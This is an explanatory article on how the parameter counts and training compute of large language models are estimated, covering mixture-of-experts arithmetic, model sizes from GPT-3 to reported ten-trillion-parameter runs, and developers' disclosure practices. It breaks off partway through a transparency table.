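# Frontier AI models above ten trillion parameters: how their size is estimated and who is told

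## Parameters, active parameters and training compute

The size of a large language model usually means its number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts. In 2026, company statements and press reports put several models in training at about ten trillion parameters, but most of the leading laboratories publish no count for their main models. Laws on large models mostly use training compute instead, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that go into training. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP and treats the number of parameters only as one criterion for designating further models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of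 practice*, the European Commission's reason for using compute is that it combines parameters and training examples in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

Knowing that a model has ten trillion parameters is not enough to work out its training compute, which is the legally relevant figure. The calculation also requires the number of parameters used to process each piece of text and the amount of text used in training.

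### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers multiply by large matrices. The entries of these matrices make up nearly all of the model's parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them over many steps so that the model predicts the next token better.

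A model's parameter count follows from its shape. Almost all current language models use the Transformer architecture. For a standard Transformer, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the count as 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which comes to about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to process every token.

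In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model's size can therefore be given as its total parameters, which are all the ones it stores, or its active parameters, which are the ones that process a given token.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, contains enough dimensions to rebuild both numbers. The model has 78 layers, and 39 of them hold 512 experts each, of which the router picks 8 per token. One expert consists of two matrices with about 47 million parameters between them. Multiplying out the rest of the published dimensions gives this breakdown, in billions:

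| Part of the model | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 512 in each of 39 layers | 942.2 | 14.7 |
| Attention, in all 78 layers | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Dense feed-forward blocks, in the other 39 layers | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Routers, and projections into and out of the expert layers | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Vocabulary matrix | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Sum, before rounding | 962 | 34.7 |

The sums match the 962 billion total and 34.7 billion active parameters that Microsoft AI lists and rounds to "1T" and "35B". The experts hold almost all of the parameters, but more than half of the computation on each token happens outside them, so about 1 in 28 parameters is active even though the router picks only 1 expert in 64. Microsoft labels this trillion-parameter model "Mid-Sized" on its product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*.

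### From parameters to training compute

The usual rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

which people in the field write as 6ND. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations. Training then runs backwards through the same layers, and here each matrix needs two multiplications of the same size as the forward one: one carries the error signal back to the layer below, and the other works out how to correct the matrix itself. That makes 4 more. The factor is still standard, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models scale, uses the same 2 plus 4.

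Kaplan and colleagues were writing about dense models. In a mixture of experts, an expert that the router doesn't select for a token does no arithmetic for it, so training compute should be estimated from the active parameter count. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) state in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, that active parameters determine the training compute and that inactive ones are a "free" budget for making the model bigger.

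Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. For this phase of Microsoft's model, the rule gives 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total of one trillion parameters instead of the 35 billion active ones would give 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is nearly 29 times too much and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

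The 30 trillion figure counts tokens processed, including repeats. Microsoft AI had 29.2 trillion distinct tokens available but used them unevenly. The training run went through the mathematics data more than five times on average, the code about twice, and only about half of the general web text. Two shorter "mid-training" phases of 3.4 trillion and 150 billion tokens followed pre-training, and including them brings the estimate to about 7.0 × 10²⁴.

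Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) describes both hardware-based and architecture-based approaches in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. Microsoft's pre-training ran on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips, each with a nominal peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, at about 20% of that peak. Overhead took 51 hours, a tenth of the running time, leaving about 459 productive hours. Multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the productive time gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, within a tenth of the 6ND figure for the same phase. The match is probably a bit lucky, since the 20% is rounded.

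Part of the remaining gap arises because 6ND leaves out attention, the operation in which a token draws on the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute as the context gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term for it because they worked with only 1,024 tokens of context. Microsoft's model was pre-trained on stretches of 16,384 tokens, and applying their formula for attention to it adds about 7%. The increase would be larger if attention covered the whole stretch in every layer, but in 65 of the 78 layers it is limited to a window of 512 tokens. In the last mid-training phase, the context reaches 262,144 tokens and attention takes about as much compute as all the active parameters, so 6ND captures roughly half of the total for that phase. The phase was short enough that the error has little effect on the total for the whole training run.

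Other omissions are harder to quantify. Microsoft AI repeated some intermediate calculations to save memory, and neither 6ND nor its 20% utilization figure includes those operations. Post-training, the later phases that shape a model for use, is also missing. In those phases, Microsoft AI trained three specialist models by reinforcement learning (one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, one for helpfulness and safety), merged them into one and trained that model again. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate its own practice answers, which takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token generated.

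Experiments also use compute. To choose between two mixtures of data, Microsoft AI trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each, for about 20 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, those two runs used 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as the final pre-training. Compute figures for a model and for the project that produced it can easily differ by a factor of two.

### Where the count itself is in dispute

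Specialists disagree about which parameters to count. The usual example is the vocabulary matrix, which turns tokens into lists of numbers and back. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because their trends were cleaner without it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, includes it. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) counts the matrix at the output but not the one at the input. The choice hardly matters for large models. The vocabulary matrix in Microsoft's model is 4% of the active parameters and about 0.1% of the total.

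Lookup tables matter much more. Cheng and colleagues describe DeepSeek's Engram, which adds huge tables of stored vectors to a mixture-of-experts model. At certain layers, a hash function (a fixed recipe) turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers. The system fetches those rows and blends them into the model's working state, and a gate suppresses them when they don't fit the context. Training adjusts the vectors, so they are parameters by any ordinary definition, but the system fetches the same number of rows per token however long the table is. In one experiment, the researchers attached tables of up to 13 billion parameters to a model with about 3 billion total and 568 million active parameters. The total grew more than fivefold and prediction kept improving, with no increase in compute per token. They also moved a table of 100 billion parameters from the accelerator's memory to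 the host computer's ordinary memory, and lost less than 3% in speed. The follow-up paper *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) calls the workload "storage-intensive yet compute-sparse".

Table parameters are useful, but not in the same way as expert parameters. At a fixed total of about 10 billion parameters, shifting a fifth of the inactive ones from experts to tables made the model slightly better. Shifting most of them made it worse, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that memory cannot replace computation in that case. A total parameter count doesn't show how many of each kind a model has.

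Recommendation systems, the software that picks which posts or products to show a user, are the extreme case. *The trade-offs of model size in large recommendation models* (Desai and Shrivastava, 2022) notes that lookup tables make up most of the size of industrial ones. *Persia* (2021), which describes a training system from the video company Kwai built for models with 100 trillion parameters, puts a Facebook recommendation model at 12 trillion. If all parameters count alike, machine learning models had passed ten trillion parameters by 2021, although these recommendation systems can't hold a conversation.

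Sharing parameters between layers distorts the count in the other direction. *M6-10T* (2021), an early paper on multi-trillion-parameter training, describes a training stage in which all layers share one set of parameters. This takes the same arithmetic as giving each layer its own parameters, but the stored count is far smaller, so using it in 6ND would greatly underestimate training compute.

Google also gives a count of "effective" parameters for its small Gemma models. Its *Gemma 3n model overview* explains that the "E2B" in one model's name stands for about 2 billion effective parameters. Running the model normally loads over 5 billion parameters, but keeping its lookup tables in cheaper storage and skipping the parts for images and sound reduces that to 1.91 billion. The effective count therefore reflects the fast memory needed to run the model, while the active count reflects the arithmetic.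 Google gives two figures for the total: 5 billion in its developer guide, *Introducing Gemma 3n*, and 6 billion on the model card, *Gemma 3n E2B*.

Numerical precision affects how much memory a model's parameters take up and how fast chips can train it, but not the parameter count or the FLOP count. A parameter takes two bytes in a 16-bit format and one in an 8-bit format. Microsoft's training run mixed 8-, 16- and 32-bit arithmetic. The 6ND formula counts an operation in any of these formats as one operation, although chips do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Anyone estimating compute from chip-hours therefore has to know which peak speed a utilization figure is based on. Microsoft AI states that it used the 16-bit peak. With the 8-bit peak and the same 20% utilization, the hardware estimate above would double.

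One name can also cover several models. The larger Gemma 3n model contains the smaller one, and Google says users can assemble models of intermediate size from the same parameters. A chat service can pass easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model under a single product name, so the product's parameter count is undefined until someone specifies the model.

### What size bears on, and what it leaves open

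Total parameters most directly affect how much a model can store. Microsoft AI tested this by keeping 8 active experts per token and raising the number available from 256 to 1,024. By its weighted average, the version with 256 experts would have needed about 35% more training compute to match the one with 1,024. The gain was largest, at 41%, on tests of general knowledge, as one would expect if the extra experts serve partly as storage. The total also determines how much memory a developer needs to run the model.

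Speed and much of the cost of answering depend more on the active parameter count than on the total. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 lists a dense model with 30.7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 25.2 billion total and 3.8 billion active. According to the card, the mixture of experts runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model and scores 82.6% on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 85.2% for the dense model. The gap is wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, where the mixture of experts scores 8.7% and the dense model 19.5%.

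Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of training data, which developers choose separately. Microsoft trained its model on about 860 tokens per active parameter. The company runs most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200, and training a model of the same size at that ratio would have taken about an eighth to a quarter of the compute.

Size is only one of the things that determine a model's capability. Larger models do better when all else is equal, but the gains are modest. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters lowered the prediction error by about 5%, in dense models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with enough data. Models usually differ in data and method too, and those differences can outweigh a large difference in size. An earlier Microsoft AI model with 23 billion active and 612 billion total parameters predicted held-out text better than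 DeepSeek V3.2, which has 37 billion active and 685 billion total, on all four of Microsoft's tests. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because the margin was under 1% on three of the tests and Microsoft chose all four, including one that used its own code as the text.

The Gemma models show a larger effect. Google DeepMind reports that its 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored 77.2% on MMLU Pro, while the older 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 67.6%. Gemma 3 ran without step-by-step reasoning, which explains some of the gap, and perhaps much of it. The smallest Gemma 4 model, which has 5.1 billion parameters including its embedding tables, scored 60.0%, below Gemma 3, even with reasoning available.

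Models of nearly equal size can also perform very differently. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active and 1 trillion total parameters, very close to Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. Its successor, K2.6, scores 66.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working at a computer's command line, while MAI-Thinking-1 scores 46.0%. Microsoft AI took the Kimi score from Moonshot's publications, so the test conditions may differ. It also says that it did not train its model on tasks of that kind, which is a fair explanation of the gap and is unrelated to the number of parameters.

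### Four grades of evidence

Since a count can mean several things and come from several places, each size from here on carries one of four labels:

- A disclosed size is one that the developer has published in a technical document, or that anyone can count in an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are available for download.
- An announced size comes from a company or its executive without technical documentation, for instance in an interview or a post on social media.
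- A reported size comes from the press or another third party on the word of sources.
- An estimated size is an inference by outsiders from indirect evidence, such as the price or speed of a closed model, one that they can use only through a company's service.

The labels describe how far an outsider can check a number, which is related to its accuracy but not the same. A careful estimate may be closer to the truth than a boast in round numbers. Disclosed sizes can also conflict, as with the 5 and 6 billion for Gemma 3n, but anyone who doubts those figures can download the model and count its parameters. Outsiders can't do that with an executive's "ten trillion". The executive may not even say whether the figure is total or active parameters, and in a model built like Microsoft's, the total is 28 times the active count.

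## Model sizes from GPT-3 to the reported ten-trillion-parameter runs

### Growth up to GPT-4, and the reversal

OpenAI disclosed that its first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018 and that GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably had about 1.8 trillion, but that size is only reported, because OpenAI left it out of the model's technical report.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, a newsletter issue from the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) extended the growth rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4, a factor of ten in two years and nine months. At that rate, models of close to ten trillion parameters should have appeared by December 2024. Models would have reached about 30 trillion by August 2026, so even the largest claims of that year are well below the old trend.

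Instead, the best models became smaller. Erdil estimates from serving speed and price that OpenAI's GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. These estimates are loose, and Erdil says the one for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. The open-weight models of the time are firmer evidence. The two best by the quality index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, were Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Both are dense models smaller than GPT-3, yet they did better on benchmarks overall than the original GPT-4. It would be odd if OpenAI and Anthropic had needed ten times as many parameters for similar results while charging much less than before.

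### Why the models of 2024 were smaller

Part of the explanation is that developers corrected how they split a training budget between parameters and data. On a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any budget increase into parameters. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended a very different balance, roughly 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

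The Chinchilla ratio minimizes the compute needed to *train* a model to a given level, but doesn't account for the compute needed to run it. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, so serving users has taken as much compute as training once the model has processed about three times as many tokens for them as it was trained on. Erdil argues that demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 far exceeded what developers had planned for, which made it worthwhile to train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla ratio implies. The extra training happens only once, and the smaller model then needs less compute for every answer. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both included a 70-billion-parameter model, and Meta used the extra compute for the Llama 3 version to train on more data instead of making the model larger.

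Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one. In the simplest method, the large model writes training data for the small one. Other methods use the large model's internal states or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both distilled from something larger. If so, the model a company sells may not be its largest, and estimates based on price and speed apply only to the one it sells.

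Reasoning models gave developers another reason to keep models small. Developers used to consider a model fast enough if it kept up with human reading. When a model writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token the user sees, speed and cost per token matter much more, and a smaller model improves both. Finally, developers were starting to train on synthetic data that other models had generated using considerable compute. This let them use more compute per training token without enlarging the model.

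All of these pushed in the same direction at about the same time, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

Analysts at Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier. They reasoned that new reasoning methods had made post-training so effective that OpenAI got better results by post-training a smaller model heavily than by adding more pre-training. Applying the same post-training to a model of GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and compute than OpenAI could spare with competitors close behind. The analysts expected this to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing quickly and couldn't keep growing at that rate without larger overall training budgets. Their conclusion is about compute rather than size, but it implies that a developer's newest model need not be its largest.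 OpenAI has published neither the training compute nor the size of either model.

### The return to growth

Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. The move to the Chinchilla ratio could happen only once, and demand was unlikely to jump again as sharply as in 2023. There is also a limit to what very small models can do, however good their data. Better hardware favours larger models too, because they tend to gain more from a bigger inference budget, while small ones may lose track of long contexts or miss the more complex patterns.

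Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody outside the companies can check that forecast for the leading closed models. Among models with a published size, growth did resume, but more slowly than Erdil expected. Alibaba Cloud says its 2025 model Qwen3-Max has "over 1 trillion parameters" and was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, lists Alibaba among the first Chinese developers to pass one trillion, with a preview of Qwen3-Max in September 2025. DeepSeek followed with V4 in late April 2026. Open-weight models apparently passed GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion only in July 2026, more than three years after GPT-4 came out.

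Mixture-of-experts designs made the return to larger models practical. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released that July, stores 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only 104 billion of them per token, while GPT-3 uses all 175 billion. Apart from attention, Kimi K3 therefore does less computation per token than GPT-3 did in 2020. Developers can add experts without slowing the model much, provided they have enough memory to store them.

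At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, the type Erdil used in modelling GPT-4's serving costs, holds about 1.1 terabytes, so the model has to be spread over several servers, and the links between servers are slower than those within them. Nvidia's newer rack systems connect 72 chips at full speed, and a rack of GB300 chips has about 20 terabytes of memory. Ten trillion parameters at one byte each would fill half of that, so models of this size are now practical for a company that can buy the racks.

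Attention now takes less compute as well. In linear attention, the layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the work per token no longer grows with the length of the text. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an analysis from Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技), points out that Alibaba and Moonshot use nearly the same mix of linear and ordinary attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 69 linear layers and 23 ordinary ones, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 69 and 24. This matters for size because a developer can use the compute saved on attention for the rest of the model.

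Training software has improved too. According to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a 28 November news item on the Russian site iXBT, Nvidia trained an in-house mixture of experts with two trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300 chips at 13 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In clusters this large, chips can sit idle while parameters travel between them. Nvidia's system schedules the transfers separately for each matrix multiplication, so that most happen while the chips are calculating. Going from 4,096 to 12,288 chips gave 98.2% of the ideal speed-up. Each chip performed about 1.06 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly twice the rate Microsoft reached in training MAI-Thinking-1, though Nvidia used a newer chip and possibly lower numerical precision.

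A trillion parameters is now within reach of fairly small companies. The Indian start-up Sarvam is preparing a trillion-parameter model, nearly ten times the size of its current one. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar says data, compute and research will cost $150–200 million in total (Mint, *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar*). In October 2026 the company was still setting up the cluster and expected training to take three or four months after that.

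Sizes may not keep rising at the old pace. Erdil calculated that the hardware of 2024 could serve a model of about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for around $3,000 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o at the time. Few customers would pay that much, and Erdil guessed that models of one to ten trillion parameters with long reasoning would outcompete anything that large. Erdil also gave a 60% chance that, after the next generation arrived, sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. The guess of one to ten trillion has held up well so far, at least for models whose size is known.

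### The largest disclosed sizes of 2026

These are the largest language models of 2026 with a published total:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| MAI-Base-2 | Microsoft | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | 35 |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | – | – |
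| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.05 trillion | – | – |

Reuters gives only total parameter counts for the DeepSeek and Meituan models, which led the Chinese industry until Kimi K3 appeared. Mistral Large 4 is also a mixture of experts, so its active parameter count must be well below 1.05 trillion.

Moonshot called Kimi K3 the world's largest open-weight model when it unveiled it on 17 July, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The parameter count is easy to check against the dimensions in the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The model has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain 896 experts each. Every expert works on a compressed vector of 3,584 numbers and has an inner width of 3,072. If each expert consists of three matrices of that shape, as is usual, it has about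 33 million parameters, and all the experts together have 2.72 trillion. Attention, the vocabulary and the remaining parts easily account for the rest of the total.

Secondary accounts are less reliable, even for a model that anyone can download. The article by 腾讯科技 gives Kimi K3's layer count as 96 in one paragraph and 93 in another, and its active parameter count as 103 billion instead of 104 billion. These errors are harmless, but the same kind of error has occurred with a much larger number.

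#### The 3.5 trillion figure for Qwen 3.8

Alibaba gave 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters when it announced Qwen3.8-Max, and the model card from Qwen, its model team, has the same numbers. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese commentary published on 11 August 2026, wrongly lists Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, which would make it the largest model in the table by some distance.

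The card's dimensions rule out 3.5 trillion parameters. The model has 92 layers with 512 experts each, a width of 8,192 and an inner width of 2,048 per expert. Each expert has three matrices of that shape, which hold about 50 million parameters, so all the experts together have 2.37 trillion. To reach 3.5 trillion, the model would need about 745 experts in every layer. Alibaba released the weights on 13 August, two days after the commentary appeared, so anyone can now count the parameters. The Chinese press had reported the correct figure by 6 August.

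#### Microsoft and the late releases of 2026

Microsoft matched the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the autumn. On 15 October it announced that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, using 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). The model was still in post-training at that point. Microsoft plans to license the weights to trusted partners, so the public won't be able to count the parameters as it can with Kimi K3. Whether the parameter count is classed as disclosed or announced depends on whether the announcement counts as technical documentation.

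The announced size is at least consistent with the other numbers in the announcement. The run took about 14.6 million chip-hours, 3.5 times as many as the pre-training of MAI-Thinking-1 on the same type of chip. If the chips worked at the same average rate in both runs, training compute was about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing by 6 × 80 billion active parameters gives about 50 trillion tokens, a plausible increase from the 30 trillion that Microsoft used for the earlier model. The calculation supports the active count much more than the total, because experts that a token doesn't use add nothing to the compute.

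Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. ANI's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* calls it a 3-trillion-parameter model, which would be a new record, but quotes Moonshot as calling it "3T-class". Moonshot describes the model as an upgrade of Kimi K3 that used much more compute in post-training. Post-training doesn't normally change the number of parameters, so the figure is most likely 2.8 trillion, rounded up. Moonshot said it would release the full weights by 4 November, which would allow an exact count.

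No general-purpose language model that a company offers or is known to be preparing has a disclosed size above about three trillion parameters. Technical papers describe larger models. The Facebook recommendation model in the Persia paper had 12 trillion parameters, and the M6-10T project reached ten trillion in a 2021 demonstration of training methods. We can infer little from either about the models in the claims below, which all rest on weaker evidence.

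### xAI's runs of 6 and 10 trillion

The claim with the clearest original source is Elon Musk's. On 8 April 2026 he listed the models that his company xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, was training, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. Musk is in a position to know these sizes, but he announced them while the models were still in training, so the plans could still change or the training could fail.

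xAI has since announced the sizes of smaller models as well. It finished training Grok V9-Medium with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times the size of the model it had in service, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). In July, Musk wrote that Grok 4.6 would have two trillion parameters and would complete its initial training within a week. He expected it to beat the 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok 4.5 in every respect while running at nearly the same speed. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段* (2026), which reported the post, noted that xAI had published neither training details nor full specifications for the model.

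Later that year, Musk predicted on X that the company would have models in the class of Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 within two or three months. According to TecnoAndroid's *Colossus 2, Musk punta su 660.000 GPU Blackwell entro il 2026*, he was comparing capability and gave no parameter count. One estimate puts Fable 5 at around five trillion parameters, but using it to link the prediction to the 6-trillion-parameter run would be adding one guess to another. Neither this account nor the July one mentions the two large runs from the April list, and there is no public sign that xAI has completed either.

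A lack of chips is unlikely to be the reason. Musk's target for the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis is 660,000 Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, about 40 times as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2. He admits that bringing so much computing power online quickly is extremely complicated. But a small part of the site would be enough to train a ten-trillion-parameter model if it had the same proportion of active parameters as the models in the table, which would be roughly 290 to 400 billion.

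### ByteDance

In *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型*, published in the Chinese business publication LatePost on 6 August 2026, 陈 and 高 (2026) reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was discussing a model of more than five trillion parameters. They wrote that the plan was at an early stage and cautioned that the company might never release such a model. But the next day the Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance was already training a model with as many as ten trillion parameters. The model was in pre-training, which usually lasts three to six months, according to the newspaper.

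Both are reported sizes. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report, and ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The Reuters story and a similar one in Mint add no evidence about the size, so the Financial Times is the only source for the ten-trillion-parameter figure in all three stories.

The sizes are compatible, since "more than five" could mean ten. The stages are harder to reconcile. Perhaps the sources worked in different parts of the company, or the Financial Times' sources counted preliminary runs as pre-training. LatePost also reported that Seed, ByteDance's model division, was rearranging its teams and resources for the project. Two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) described the reorganization as newly completed. That timing and the word "plans"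 in the headline fit somewhat better with the early stage that LatePost described, although a company can reorganize a team in the middle of a training run.

LatePost also reports a motive for the plan. Seed's February 2026 language model had made little impression, while smaller Chinese rivals were catching up with the best closed models. Several employees told 陈 and 高 that this was one reason ByteDance planned to train a model several times the size of its competitors' in one step, instead of chasing them at the same scale. A person close to Seed compared this to a gamble. Zhang Yiming, the company's founder, had told Seed's staff two weeks earlier that he would accept lagging behind for a while if they aimed for the highest possible intelligence. He opposed distillation because he thought copying what Anthropic's Claude can already do would bring ByteDance closer to it but hardly ever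 past it. A company with this view has more reason to train a very large model of its own, which makes the project more believable but gives little indication of the exact number of parameters.

The lack of a release by November isn't evidence against either report. If pre-training had just begun when the Financial Times wrote about it and takes three to six months, it would end between November 2026 and February 2027, and post-training would follow.

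### Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The August Financial Times report also gives the best-known figures for Anthropic's models, about eight trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and about five trillion for Fable 5, and attributes them to "industry estimates". These figures belong near the bottom of the estimated grade because Reuters and Mint relayed them without saying who made the estimates or how. Reuters notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose parameter counts for these models. In June, the South China Morning Post's Chang said only that both are estimated to have trillions of parameters.

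Mint nevertheless repeated both figures within days. The TMTPost commentary that gave the wrong size for Qwen 3.8 also repeated the eight-trillion figure, and it misattributed Mythos 5 to OpenAI. News stories that describe ByteDance's model as close to Mythos in size are comparing an unverified report about ByteDance's model with an unexplained estimate for Mythos.

The chief executive of Cursor, a popular AI code editor, gave a different number, saying that only Anthropic had reached about ten trillion parameters. He doesn't speak for Anthropic, so this is a reported size rather than an announced one. He may well have good information, because Cursor depends on the leading models and its staff deal with the companies that make them. He may also have been repeating industry talk.

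Eight and ten trillion don't really conflict at this level of precision. They could be the same estimate rounded differently, or refer to two different models. Their rough agreement only weakly supports either figure, because "industry estimates" presumably consist of remarks like this one. Independent evidence would have to come from the models themselves, such as tests of how many obscure facts Fable 5 can reproduce.

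If the remark is correct that only Anthropic had reached ten trillion parameters, then xAI's largest run was unfinished or had not counted as a success at the time. This is consistent with Musk's list, which described models in training.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 and "Bel"

For OpenAI there are only rumours. TMTPost's commentary of 11 August opens with the rumour that the forthcoming GPT-6 had as many as ten trillion parameters, and gives no source. The commentary also gets the size of one model and the maker of another wrong within the same few lines, so it is poor support for a number that nobody can check.

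The release of GPT-6 Astra in September didn't make its size any clearer, because benchmark results are weak evidence of size. Moonshot reports scores of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to ANI. The gap could mean that Astra is smaller than rumoured, or that Moonshot concentrated on tasks of this kind and chose to publish a test on which its model does well.

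Rumours have also circulated about a very large OpenAI model called "Bel". They could be the same story under another name. A size needs an identifiable source to be graded even as "reported".

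## What developers publish and what public databases record

The best source on a model's size would be the developer's own documentation. Developers usually release a model with a model card or system card, which describes what the model can do, how they tested it and what safeguards it has. These documents can be very long and still not reveal the model's size. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns such documents into trading cards, but outsiders don't know how many parameters the model has.

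The *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. A summary by Fudan University names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among these developers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google took so long to publish its model card and report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers raised the issue.

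### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. The third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators, judging each company by its flagship model as of May 2025. It still seemed to be the latest edition in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) presented it as current.

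Seven of the companies filled in their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or publish more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

One indicator, "basic model properties", covers the model's size, inputs, outputs, components and architecture. Others cover the amount of training data, the compute used in the final training run, and the compute used in the whole project, including experiments. There is no separate indicator for active parameters.

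Six companies met the indicator that includes size: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. Wan and colleagues don't list them, but the names can be inferred from the scores for each group of indicators. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for information about the model itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also points this out. Anthropic scored one point in that group. Only seven companies scored anything in the group, and seven met the indicator for naming the models that their own derive from, so Anthropic's point must be for that indicator.

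Five of the six companies that met the indicator had released their flagship's weights, so anyone could have counted the parameters anyway. Among the eight companies with closed flagships, only Writer, which sells to businesses, met it. A company that disclosed its parameter count but not its architecture would have failed, so the scores may slightly overstate how secretive companies are about size.

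These are the results for the main developers, with IBM and Writer for comparison:

| Developer | Flagship model | Basic properties, including size | Amount of training data | Compute of final training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | no | no | no |
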